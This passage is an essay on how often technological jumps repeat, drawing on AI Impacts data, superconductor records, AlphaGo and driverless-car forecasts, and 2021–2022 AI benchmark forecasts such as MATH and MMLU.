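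The robustness test also tends to exclude second jumps. The Meidum pyramid, the next to break the record after Djoser's, was another large discontinuity, but Grace did not count it as robust because the first jump had left the trend unclear. A jump that comes soon after another will often fail the test for this reason, so the 17% probably understates how often large jumps repeat. The wider count may overstate it, since errors and gaps in old data can look like jumps. For example, two obscure cotton gins of 1747 and 1788 appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of their time, possibly because records of earlier machines are missing.

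AI Impacts followed some trends for thousands of years and others for only a few. More jumps can occur over a longer period, so the unequal periods could partly explain why jumps clustered in certain trends. When AI Impacts excluded trends that it had not searched thoroughly enough to find a second jump, the share with another large, robust jump rose only from 17% to 20%.

The choice of trends also distorts the comparison. The group mostly investigated technologies that someone had suggested were likely to have had jumps. This raises the number of first jumps more than second ones, and makes the average of 0.37 too high for an ordinary trend. The true chance of a second jump may therefore be below 17%, and the match with the model could hide a modest tendency for jumps to repeat.

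Trends averaged 0.001 large robust discontinuities a year, or about a 1% chance per decade. Trends with at least one such jump averaged 0.002 a year, but excluding trends with no jumps necessarily raises the average. A forecaster who assumed that all these trends shared one rate, and used the 14 jumps as the starting count in the gamma–Poisson update, would raise the expected rate by only about 7% after a fifteenth jump.

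### Faster progress after a jump

Rapid progress can follow a jump even without a second jump. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace concludes that fast progress is much more likely after a discontinuity, but calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

The 14 trends are 70% of the 20 that had any discontinuity, which supports Grace's inference. But many of these trends had several discontinuities, and the figure doesn't show how many individual jumps began a faster period.

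The group's method of measuring jumps also explains part of the overlap, because a faster trend can count as a jump even without a single large leap. Flight airspeed records rose by about 16 mph a year until the British Fairey Delta 2 broke the record in 1956, and by 129 mph a year afterwards. One year of progress at the new rate equals eight years at the old one. If speeds rose smoothly at the new rate, a record set a year and a half into the faster period would still be more than ten years ahead of the old trend and would count as a discontinuity.

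Periods of fast progress also end. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) examines 11 series, many of them from the same investigation, and finds 23 periods of progress averaging 20 years and 18 plateaus averaging 21 years. AI Impacts identified the periods and plateaus by eye, without statistical tests. The land speed record rose by 1.8 mph a year until around the time of the first jet-propelled car, then by 164 mph a year, and then did not change for 27 years from 1970. Lasers increased the maximum intensity of artificial light ten-billion-fold in 16 years, after which the record did not rise for 19 years.

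These findings support a limited version of the narrow inference. After a jump, faster progress on the same measure is fairly common and may last for years. But a forecaster who extends the new rate for several decades will often be wrong.

### Superconductors

Superconductors show both sides of this. They carry electricity with no resistance when cooled below a certain temperature, which researchers have been trying to raise since 1911. The first known superconductor, mercury, had to be cooled to 4.2 kelvin (about 4 degrees Celsius above absolute zero). By 1974 the record was 23.2 kelvin, and many physicists thought theory ruled out superconductivity much above 30 kelvin.

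In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at 35 kelvin. The discovery won a Nobel Prize and surprised physicists, partly because ceramics seemed unlikely to superconduct. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* puts the discontinuity at only 26 years, and Grace did not consider it robust because earlier progress had been uneven. A related ceramic, YBCO, reached 93 kelvin the next year. At the earlier rate of 0.41 kelvin a year, the 58-kelvin gain would have taken about 141 years. It took one, a discontinuity of 140 years. A third material reached 105 kelvin later in 1987, and by 1988 the record was around 125 kelvin.

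Anyone who reacted to the 1986 discovery by expecting more records soon was therefore right. But progress then slowed, and the record at normal pressure reached 133 kelvin in 1993 and stayed there for more than three decades. Someone who extended the pace of the first two years after the discovery, about 45 kelvin a year, would have expected superconductors at room temperature (about 298 kelvin) by 1992.

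Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench*, raised the ambient-pressure record to 151 kelvin using the same material that set the 1993 record. Squeezing the material raises its superconducting temperature, and they found that they could keep much of this gain by cooling the squeezed sample to 4.2 kelvin and then quickly releasing the pressure. The gain is fragile, and one sample's superconducting temperature fell from 147 to 143 kelvin after the researchers warmed it to room temperature. The record rose 18 kelvin in 33 years, or about 0.55 kelvin a year, which is close to the rate before 1986.

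Record superconducting temperatures have risen much faster under high pressure. The 1993 material reached 164 kelvin in 1994 at 31 gigapascals, about 300,000 times atmospheric pressure. Hydrogen-rich compounds called hydrides later reached 203 kelvin and then about 250. *Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports a hydride of lanthanum and scandium that superconducts at 298 kelvin under 260 gigapascals. Physics World's *Ternary hydride shows signs of room-temperature superconductivity at high pressures* compares this to the pressure at the center of the Earth. Song and colleagues measured zero resistance and showed that a magnetic field lowered the superconducting temperature, as expected for a superconductor. Their samples were too small to test whether the material expels magnetic fields, the other standard sign of superconductivity.

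If high-pressure results count, the record rose from 133 kelvin in 1993 to 298 in 2025, or about 5 kelvin a year. This is close to the 5.7 kelvin a year that AI Impacts gives for the period after 1986, but that figure is an average over very uneven progress. The group's data end in 2015 with a hydride under pressure. A straight line from 35 kelvin in 1986 to 203 in 2015 rises by 5.8 kelvin a year, even though AI Impacts, in a later study of plateaus, describes the record as flat for 27 years from 1988.

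The fast progress in hydrides also had a different cause. Song and colleagues write that work on hydrides was slow for decades until researchers learned to predict by computer which crystal structures would form. Hydrides also superconduct by a different mechanism from the ceramics of 1986 and 1987, so the success of the ceramics was a poor guide to when hydrides would arrive. Among the ceramics, *Evidence for superconductivity at 190 K in a pressure-overdoped cuprate* (Mark, Do and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of superconductivity at 190 kelvin under 60 gigapascals. This is 26 kelvin above the 1994 result, a gain of less than one kelvin a year.

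### Pyramids, a giant ship and two cables

The Egyptian pyramids had a shorter burst of progress and a much longer plateau. According to Grace, the tallest structures grew from five to 13 meters over about seven thousand years, and then the Pyramid of Djoser reached 62.5 meters. Over about a century, five successive record-breaking pyramids raised the maximum height to 146.5 meters. Nobody built anything taller until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311, and nothing was more than 20% taller until the Eiffel Tower in 1889. Someone who saw Djoser's pyramid built would have been right to expect taller ones within a lifetime, but wrong to expect the same pace for another century.

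The *Great Eastern* was a jump in ship size, but faster progress did not follow it. The ship, designed by the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel, weighed about five times as much as any before it, but its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years. Shipbuilders took about four decades to build a heavier one. They evidently had little reason to repeat a jump that had lost so much money.

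The transatlantic telegraph is the best example of one large jump soon leading to another. Before 1858, a message from New York to London took more than a week by ship. The first cable carried a 98-word message in 16 hours, or about six words an hour, and failed after about a month. At that speed, a ship would have been faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words. The first cable had shown that the idea worked but left enormous room for improvement. The second, in 1866, was so much faster that the first jump almost disappears on Grace's graph. Cyrus West Field, a businessman, led both projects, and Grace attributes most of the eight-year gap to a lack of support after the first failure.

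The only other trend with two large robust jumps was the speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic. Aircraft produced the first in 1919 and missiles the second in 1957. The jumps came 38 years apart and from different technologies, so they are a poor example of one surprise being a sign of another.

There is also little sign that a jump in one field brought on jumps in others. Grace doubts that the *Great Eastern* and telegraph jumps caused one another, even though the ship laid the second telegraph cable. She suggests that the period may have been unusually favorable to ambitious individuals with expensive projects. All ten large robust jumps except Djoser's pyramid occurred between 1858 and 1987, an average of one every 16 years across all 38 trends, so even someone watching every trend would usually have waited a long time for the next one.

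### Jumps that people could have foreseen

Some people may have expected a discontinuity before it happened, so it was not necessarily a surprise. AI Impacts extrapolated from earlier records long afterwards and compared each new record with the result. It did not collect predictions made at the time.

The missile of 1957 is a good example. An unpowered object must move fast to travel far, and Grace calculates that a missile needs a speed of roughly 7,000 knots to cross even the narrowest part of the Atlantic. The plane that held the payload record in 1945 flew at 288 knots. Unless planes had become enormously faster first, the first missile that could cross the Atlantic was bound to break the record by a huge margin. Someone who saw rockets improving faster than planes could have predicted this jump years ahead.

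Planes caused a similar jump in the record speed for crossing the Atlantic. In 1903 the Wright brothers' plane could fly at about 30 mph, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. But planes could not fly that far until 1919, when they were about four times as fast as the liners, so sixteen years of steady improvement in planes entered the record all at once. Such a jump gives little reason to expect another of the same kind, because the new record already includes that improvement.

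The size of a jump also depends on the curve researchers use for earlier progress. AI Impacts found 17 discontinuities across two measures of Royal Navy ship size when it assumed linear or exponential growth, but none when it assumed faster-than-exponential growth. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, an independent study by Nuño Sempere, shows the same problem with the time needed to travel around the world. Sempere found jumps in 1586, 1870, 1931 and 1961, the last being Yuri Gagarin's spaceflight. Gagarin's flight was 27.5 years ahead of the trend if each halving of the time counts as equal progress, but only one year ahead if each hour saved counts as equal progress.

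People who know a technology better may not be surprised by a jump in its performance. Before making their room-temperature superconductor, members of Song's team had calculated that it would work at 296 kelvin under 250 gigapascals, and the best sample reached 298. Anyone who trusted the calculation would have expected a record far above the old one. The 1986 ceramic raised the record temperature only modestly, but few physicists had thought that increase possible.

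### A broader list of technologies

AI Impacts found a large, robust jump in 32% of the trends it studied, but it treats this figure as an upper limit for technologies in general because it looked for trends that were likely to contain jumps. Sempere later tried to get a fairer estimate by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia history of technology, which was not compiled with jumps in mind. After reading briefly about each, Sempere judged that 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the technologies, or 24%, had a big jump.

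Sempere guessed that a more thorough investigation would confirm a third of these 12 as large and robust, and so estimated a roughly 10% chance that a technology ever has such a jump. Excluding printing, the first big jump came on average 88 years after a technology began, counting from 1750 for older technologies. From this, Sempere inferred a chance of about 1% a year for technologies that ever have such a jump, or 0.1% a year for a technology picked at random.

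A researcher from the AI Impacts project replied that the two studies had counted different things. The group's 32% was the share of promising, carefully measured trends that contained a large robust jump, while Sempere had estimated how many ordinary technologies look promising. Eight technologies appeared on both lists. Sempere had marked seven of them as plausible big jumps, and the group had confirmed three of those seven as large and robust. That is 43%, a little more than the third Sempere had assumed.

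The same researcher thought the estimate might still be too high for a single technology. Some entries on the list were as broad as robotics, and a broad field has many places where a jump could occur. Sempere checked this and found big jumps in 24% of both the broad and the narrow entries, but eight shared cases and 50 entries are too few to settle this. These estimates also concern a technology's first jump, so they don't show whether a second becomes more likely afterwards.

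For AI, Sempere raised the chance of a large robust jump to about 30%, and the yearly chance to 2% if AI is the kind of technology that has one. Together these imply a chance of about 0.6% a year. Sempere called the adjustment unprincipled and gave as one possible reason that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, may have been a jump. A commenter disagreed, because OpenAI had built GPT-3 to see whether a known relationship between model size and performance would continue to hold, and it did. The two AI trends that AI Impacts had measured, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and image recognition errors from 2010 to 2012, contained no discontinuity of even ten years' progress.

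## Go in 2016 and driverless cars after 2005

Neither of those trends covers Go or driving, where a sudden success led many people to expect more. In March 2016 a Go program beat one of the world's best players, and a little over a year later the best humans could no longer compete. Five robot vehicles finished a desert race in 2005, after none had come close the year before. A company first offered the public rides with no one at the wheel 15 years later.

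### What people expected from Go programs

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround more territory than their opponent. After one move each, there are about 130,000 possible positions, compared with 400 in chess. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) quotes the astrophysicist Piet Hut, who said in 1997 that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat humans at Go. A computer did so 19 years later, in 2016.

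*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo. One neural network, trained on 30 million positions from human games, suggested promising moves. Another, trained on games the program had played against itself, estimated who was winning. A search procedure used both networks to explore likely continuations without examining every possible move. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0, and DeepMind announced the result in January 2016.

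Silver and colleagues wrote that people had believed such a win to be at least a decade away. But two of the three works they cite as support were published in 2000 and 2002, when "at least a decade" was correct. The third is a 2014 magazine article in which Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, guessed "maybe ten years" and added that he did not like to make predictions.

Other people expected the win sooner. Brundage (2016) reports in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that in 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in playing strength and predicted superhuman play in four years, about a year too early. In early 2015 Michael Bowling, who had built a program that essentially solved a form of poker, told Brundage that it would take five years at most.

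The clearest recorded probability comes from Metaculus' *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015). The question opened in December 2015, when AlphaGo had already beaten Fan Hui in secret. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), the forecast was 30% before that win was announced and 90% afterwards. A 30% outcome is a mild surprise at most. The question also covered only 2016, and a forecaster who gives an event a 30% chance each year expects it within about two years.

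The win over Lee Sedol in March surprised forecasters even less. On Good Judgment Open, another forecasting site, 571 people answered *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016). They had favored AlphaGo since 9 February and gave it about a 65% chance on the eve of the match. Yudkowsky later recalled that superforecasters had given it only a 20% chance. When others pointed to the public record, he replied that his figure was for superforecasters alone, not everyone on the site.

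Some Go players were more confident in Lee. In the Go forum discussion *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?*, Uberdude (2016) expected Lee to win 5–0 or 4–1, but was very uncertain how much AlphaGo had improved since October. AlphaGo won 4–1. With three games left, Metaculus users answering *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* gave Lee a 25% chance of winning at least one, and he won the fourth game. Forecasters may have overreacted to the first two games, but one miss is weak evidence of that.

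### How far AlphaGo was ahead of the trend

Go programs have Elo ratings, in which the gap between two players' ratings gives the stronger player's chance of winning. A gap of 230 points means a 79% chance and equals about one dan, the unit of rank for strong amateurs. Google DeepMind (2017) published approximate ratings for Crazy Stone and successive versions of AlphaGo.

To express the jump in years, we need to know how fast programs were improving before it. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* put the rate at about one dan a year, while Thompson and colleagues found an average gain of 84 Elo points a year since the 1970s. The last two columns show each program's lead over Crazy Stone divided by each of these rates.

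| Program | Elo rating | Lead in years, at one dan a year | Lead in years, at 84 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 1,900 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaGo, October 2015 (Fan Hui) | 3,100 | 5 | 14 |
| AlphaGo, March 2016 (Lee Sedol) | 3,700 | 8 | 21 |
| AlphaGo Master, May 2017 (Ke Jie) | 4,800 | 13 | 35 |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | Over 5,000 | Over 13 | Over 36 |

By AI Impacts' ten-year rule, the version that beat Fan Hui was a discontinuity at the slower rate but not at the faster one. Neither rate is ideal. The 84-point average includes AlphaGo's own gains, and Thompson and colleagues calculated it by using a European table to convert ranks to ratings, so their points may not be the same size as DeepMind's. Crazy Stone was also no longer the strongest rival program. Brundage notes that two others had recently improved by adding neural networks, and one of them, an experimental version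 of Zen, briefly reached 7 dan on a Go server in January 2016.

Some of the jump came from money and staff. AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20 people, whereas Facebook had one or two working on its Go program. The version that beat Fan Hui ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips. Brundage estimates that with 48 processors and one graphics chip, AlphaGo would have been only slightly better than Crazy Stone and Zen. People who extrapolated from the work of small teams had no reason to expect an effort of this size. Someone who knew about it could have predicted an early win. At a meeting about a year earlier, game AI experts had agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress.

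### What followed in Go and other games

After AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, it was right to expect much stronger Go programs soon. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, puts AlphaGo at the level of a 5-dan professional against Fan Hui and a 9-dan professional, the highest rank, against Lee. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player. It gained about 1,700 Elo points in the 19 months between the Fan Hui and Ke Jie matches, more than its original lead over Crazy Stone.

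Forecasters had adjusted by then. The final forecast on Metaculus' *Will a human beat AlphaGo in 2017?* (2017) was 1%, and no human did.

Before the Lee match, Brundage had named two results that would show that AlphaGo's methods were more general than they looked: reaching the same strength without learning from human games, and reaching superhuman strength in other games. Both came in 2017. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely by playing itself and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. In December DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which used the same approach to beat the leading programs at chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. Computers had already been superhuman at chess for two decades, but AlphaZero was new in using one method for several games.

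These games have fixed rules that a computer can simulate perfectly, and every game ends with a clear result, so a program can play millions of practice games against itself without risk to anyone. StarCraft, where players can't see the whole map, was harder, and DeepMind's program never became clearly superhuman at it.

The speed of the final stage is also easy to exaggerate. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that Go programs took more than 30 years to advance from human beginner level to that of the best player. Most of this progress attracted little attention outside the field.

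### Proteins, dishes and X-rays

Protein structure prediction is the best case for the broad inference outside games. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a shape, and every two years biologists hold a contest for programs that predict the shape. DeepMind's AlphaFold won in December 2018. In November 2020 its successor, AlphaFold 2, scored about 92 out of 100, high enough that the organizers considered the problem largely solved for single proteins.

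AlphaGo and AlphaFold came from the same company, and both used neural networks and a lot of computing power. Thompson and colleagues found that computing power explained 49% of the variation in strength among Go programs and 87% of the variation in scores among protein programs, though the protein figure is based on only five systems. But AlphaFold 2 learned from protein structures that biologists had already measured and didn't use AlphaGo's search or self-play. The two successes were connected, but AlphaGo's victory didn't show that its method would work on proteins.

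Household robots didn't make a similar advance. One of Yudkowsky's panelists had thought two years was too soon for a robot to put away dishes. That task requires a robot to handle objects of many shapes in a kitchen it may never have seen. When 1X began taking orders for a household humanoid in October 2025, it planned to have remote human operators guide the robot through chores it had not learned.

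In November 2016, eight months after the Lee match, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that neural networks would outperform radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. In May 2025 the New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016, and used AI to help them. Hinton told the newspaper that he had been talking only about analyzing images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

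Radiologists also consult other doctors, perform procedures and take legal responsibility for their reports, so a program can match them on one kind of scan without being able to replace them. Hinton's forecast drew on the success of neural networks with images generally, not just on AlphaGo, but it shows that even an expert can badly misjudge how much more a whole job requires than a test.

### From a desert race to a taxi service

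On 13 March 2004, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles over 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. Fifteen vehicles started. The best, from Carnegie Mellon University, got stuck after a little more than seven miles. In a second race on 8 October 2005, five of 23 starters completed a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford University's car won in just under seven hours.

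Nobody seems to have recorded a probability for the 2005 result, so we can't say how surprising it was by the definition used here. Some people thought driving was out of reach. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that would be very hard to reduce to rules. But in 2000 the US Congress had set a goal of making a third of the army's ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015, which the army missed.

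The narrow inference proved correct for the next two years. In November 2007 DARPA held an urban race at a former air base in California, where vehicles had to merge, park and obey traffic law among other moving cars. Six of the 11 finalists finished. Google hired leading members of the winning teams and started its self-driving project, later called Waymo, in 2009.

Then companies began to make public predictions:

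| Date | Who | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google | Ordinary people can use self-driving cars within five years | A trial for selected Phoenix residents began in 2017, with safety drivers |
| August 2016 | Ford | Driverless cars in large numbers for ride-hailing in 2021 | Argo AI, Ford's self-driving partner, closed in 2022 |
| September 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars within five years | Nearly all Lyft rides in 2021 had human drivers |
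| October 2016 | Elon Musk, Tesla | A car drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla made no such drive by then |
| January 2018 | Rodney Brooks, roboticist | No driverless taxis with free choice of stops in a major US city before 2032 | Waymo opened to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024 |
| April 2019 | Elon Musk, Tesla | Over a million robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla's first few began in June 2025, with employees on board |

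Most of these predictions were too early, but Brooks's was too late, unless Waymo's cars don't count as driverless because they sometimes need advice from remote staff. The companies were also seeking customers and investors, so they may have announced earlier dates than they privately expected. Even so, someone who expected driverless taxis within ten years because of the 2005 race would have been wrong. Waymo first offered the general public rides without a safety driver in October 2020, in the suburbs of Phoenix.

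By November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, November 2026). On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but kept running on city streets.

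### Why the last part took so long

Closures of that kind are rare on any one trip, but a large fleet will meet them regularly. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors company. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis the next year. Engineers can simulate such events once they have thought of them, but unlike in Go, they don't have a complete set of rules for what other people may do.

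Driving also has a far stricter standard of success. AlphaGo could lose a game to Lee Sedol and still win the match. US roads have only about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a driverless car can cover a great distance without incident and still be more dangerous than a person. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a company would need about 275 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars' death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. At the human rate, the chance of no deaths in m million miles is e^(−0.0109m), which falls to 5% at about 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take more than 12 years to cover that distance.

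Less serious crashes are more common, so their rates can be compared sooner. Waymo's own analysis covered more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The 2005 winner drove 132 miles on a course closed to ordinary traffic.

Deployment was slow even after the cars worked well in one place. A Go program needs no changes to play somewhere new, but before Waymo opens in a new city, it has to map the streets, test its cars on local roads and in local weather, set up depots and satisfy the authorities. In California, a company needs permits from two agencies to charge for driverless rides. Waymo opened to everyone in San Francisco more than three and a half years after its public launch in Phoenix.

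### The first-step fallacy

In a 2012 article, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus gave a general explanation for disappointments like these, drawing on an objection by Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who worked on early machine translation. Bar-Hillel thought optimism about AI rested on a "first-step fallacy", the mistake of treating success at the first step as evidence that the remaining steps will also succeed. Dreyfus compared this to climbing a hill and expecting to reach the sky by climbing further.

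The objection fits driving well. Following a desert track was a necessary step towards a taxi service, but it was little evidence that the cars could deal with construction closures and pedestrians, or that companies could get permits. The objection also fits radiology, where reading an image is one part of the work. Early progress was a better guide in Go, where the programs of 2011 and 2017 played the same game on the same board, and Yamashita's extrapolation was only about a year off. A first step is more informative when the later steps are similar to it and a single measure, such as playing strength, can track progress throughout.

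Dreyfus went further and concluded that there is no reason to think AI research is making progress towards human-level AI, or even that such AI is possible. This doesn't follow from the fallacy, because a first success can be poor evidence that the last step is near without being evidence that it is far away. People who used the missed deadlines of 2017 to 2021 to dismiss driverless taxis altogether were wrong too.

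Dreyfus's own denials had a mixed record. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocks Dreyfus for claiming that a computer-controlled arm could not reasonably be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. In the 1980s, an engineer at Bell Labs built a robot that could play. But Google DeepMind did not report a robot at the level of a good amateur, which won 13 of its 29 matches against people, until 2024. Papert was right about what was possible, but reaching that level took AI researchers more than half a century.

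### The fire-alarm argument

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* argues against waiting for a clear sign that general AI is close. A fire alarm lets everyone leave a building without looking foolish, because everyone knows the others have heard it too. Yudkowsky thinks that no AI result will work like this, since people will always be able to dispute what it means.

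Yudkowsky argues that the timing of an advance depends on what the leading group knows, while most experts judge from what they know themselves. In support, his essay cites Wilbur Wright and Enrico Fermi, who thought their own achievements remote or impossible two or three years beforehand. Most experts also judge difficulty by present tools, which can improve quickly. Yudkowsky estimates that in 2017 a graduate student could do in a week anything that the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier.

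AlphaGo supports the point about leading groups. From October 2015 to January 2016, DeepMind knew that a program could beat a professional, while outsiders were still debating when it would happen. Yudkowsky regarded AlphaGo as a sign that existing techniques were more general than expected, but did not claim to know how close it meant general AI was. The essay suggests that we would need to see a thousand Earths on which a computer had won at Go to find that out.

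In driving, however, people at the leading companies were often wrong, and in the opposite direction. Brin and Musk could see their engineers' latest results and still gave dates that were too early. Inside knowledge may help most when a project has nearly succeeded, as AlphaGo had, and much less when many problems remain that nobody has listed.

The Wright and Fermi examples are also weaker than they look. Wright described the 1901 remark in a 1908 speech, so it's a recollection, not a forecast recorded in advance. Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction was impossible, and a calibrated physicist who made ten such statements would expect one to be wrong.

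A reader of the essay gave an example of how this can happen without anyone making a mistake. Someone who rolls a 20-sided die until it shows a 1 should always expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before the roll that shows it. Similarly, a milestone with a 2% chance of arriving each year has an expected wait of 50 years, and a well-calibrated expert will still predict 50 years the year before it arrives. About four out of 100 such milestones will arrive within two years, and people will mostly remember those.

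To learn how often achievements that seem remote arrive soon, we would need a list of everything experts called remote at a given time, including what still hasn't been achieved. The closest thing in the essay is Yudkowsky's question to the panel about what AI could not do within two years, because the panelists had to choose their examples before knowing the outcome. One panelist named scoring 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, a type of pronoun puzzle, when the best result was 50 to 60%. A paper reporting up to 70% appeared within months, but published scores were still around 70% in early 2019, after the two years were up, and reached 90% later that year. The other example was a robot that could reliably put away dishes, and none could by the deadline. Both predictions were therefore correct, though the one about Winograd schemas held by less than a year.

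## Benchmark forecasts made in 2021 and 2022

Yudkowsky's panelists answered a question on the spot, without giving probabilities. A more careful record began in August 2021, when Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at the University of California, Berkeley, paid forecasters to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks over the next four years. On two of them, AI improved far more in the first year than the forecasters expected. Several groups then made new forecasts for the same benchmarks, so we can see what people predicted after a surprise and whether they were surprised again.

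### Two difficult tests

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, taken from sources such as practice papers for American university exams. According to Planned Obsolescence, when the test appeared in September 2020, most AI models scored about 25%, no better than guessing, while OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 44%. An expert-level score would be about 90%.

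MATH has 12,500 problems from American high-school mathematics competitions. One problem is to count the different pairs of marbles someone can choose from a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow ones (the answer is seven). A model has to produce its own answer rather than choose from a list, so guessing rarely works.

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) reported a best score of 6.9%, from a version of GPT-2 with extra training in mathematics. Models scored lower when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. Larger models scored only slightly higher than smaller ones. Hendrycks and colleagues calculated that, if this trend continued, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to score 40%, compared with about 10¹¹ in GPT-3. They concluded that progress would require new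 methods.

Six university students also tried 20 problems each, with an hour and no calculator, and got between 8 and 18 right. The sample is tiny, and a commenter on the Planned Obsolescence post who looked through the problems thought many were routine and the time limit may have held the students back. But few people seem to have expected AI to improve quickly. Steinhardt, who helped create MATH, recalls someone telling his group that the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do.

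### The first year

The forecasters made their predictions on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accuracy. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool. They gave probability distributions for the highest score any AI system would reach on each benchmark by 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first set of forecasts with the results.

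| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Knowledge of 57 subjects | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognizing actions in videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher than forecast |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognizing images that someone has altered to fool the program | 70.4% | Somewhat lower than forecast |

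The forecasters had expected the MATH record to rise by about six points, and it rose by 43. They had expected a gain of 13 points on MMLU, and the gain was about 24. Both results were in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions, so they were surprises in the sense used here. The other two forecasts were less far off, one too high and one too low.

The forecasters had expected a MATH score of 52% in June 2025, so AI had almost reached that level three years early. Steinhardt had thought even that forecast too high, writing in 2021 that the top end of his own range might not have included 50%.

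Hypermind's website limited how wide a distribution could be on some questions, which may partly explain the misses. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, thought there was about a 40% chance that the limit explained his miss on MMLU. On MATH, he was 90% sure that the result would have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit.

Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, to forecast the MATH score in 2026. Its members used a different tool with no such limit. AI's score in 2022 was around their 75th percentile for 2026, so they had given only about a 25% chance that the 2026 score would be higher than that.

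### How one paper produced the jump

Almost all of the gain on MATH came from Minerva, a version of Google's PaLM trained further on mathematical web pages and scientific papers. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*.

| System | MATH score |
|---|---|
| Best published result before Minerva | 6.9% |
| PaLM, largest version | 8.8% |
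| Minerva, largest version, one answer per problem | 33.6% |
| Minerva, largest version, most common of 64 answers | 50.3% |

The extra training added about 25 points and the voting another 17. Voting helps because there are many ways to get a problem wrong but usually few ways to get it right, so correct answers tend to agree.

Model size mattered much less. The smallest Minerva, with about 8 billion parameters, scored 14.1% even without voting, more than the largest PaLM, with 540 billion. Hendrycks and colleagues were therefore right that larger models alone would not be enough, but fairly simple new methods arrived within 15 months. Minerva also wrote out its reasoning for every problem, which had made earlier models perform worse. Forecasters could not use a trend line based on the old methods to predict how soon someone would find better ones.

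Planned Obsolescence dates the paper to 29 June 2022, the day before the forecasting deadline, while Steinhardt puts the result on the day itself. If Google had published a week later, the best published score at the deadline would still have been 6.9%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high rather than too low. (Lewkowycz and colleagues also report 19.1% for an OpenAI model, but that score was new too.) The direction of the error therefore depended on a few days, and when progress comes in a few large steps, the score on any one date is a poor measure of its pace. The surprise was still more than an accident of timing, because the forecasters had not expected such a score until 2025, and the MMLU result did not depend on Minerva.

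Forecasters can allow for such steps without raising their central estimate. Suppose there is an 80% chance that nobody finds a better method within the year and the score stays near 10%, and a 20% chance that someone does and it rises to between 30% and 60%. The median is still near 10%, but the forecast now gives some weight to a score of 50%. Lifland said he would probably have given more weight to high scores if Hypermind had let him combine several distributions in this way, as Metaculus does.

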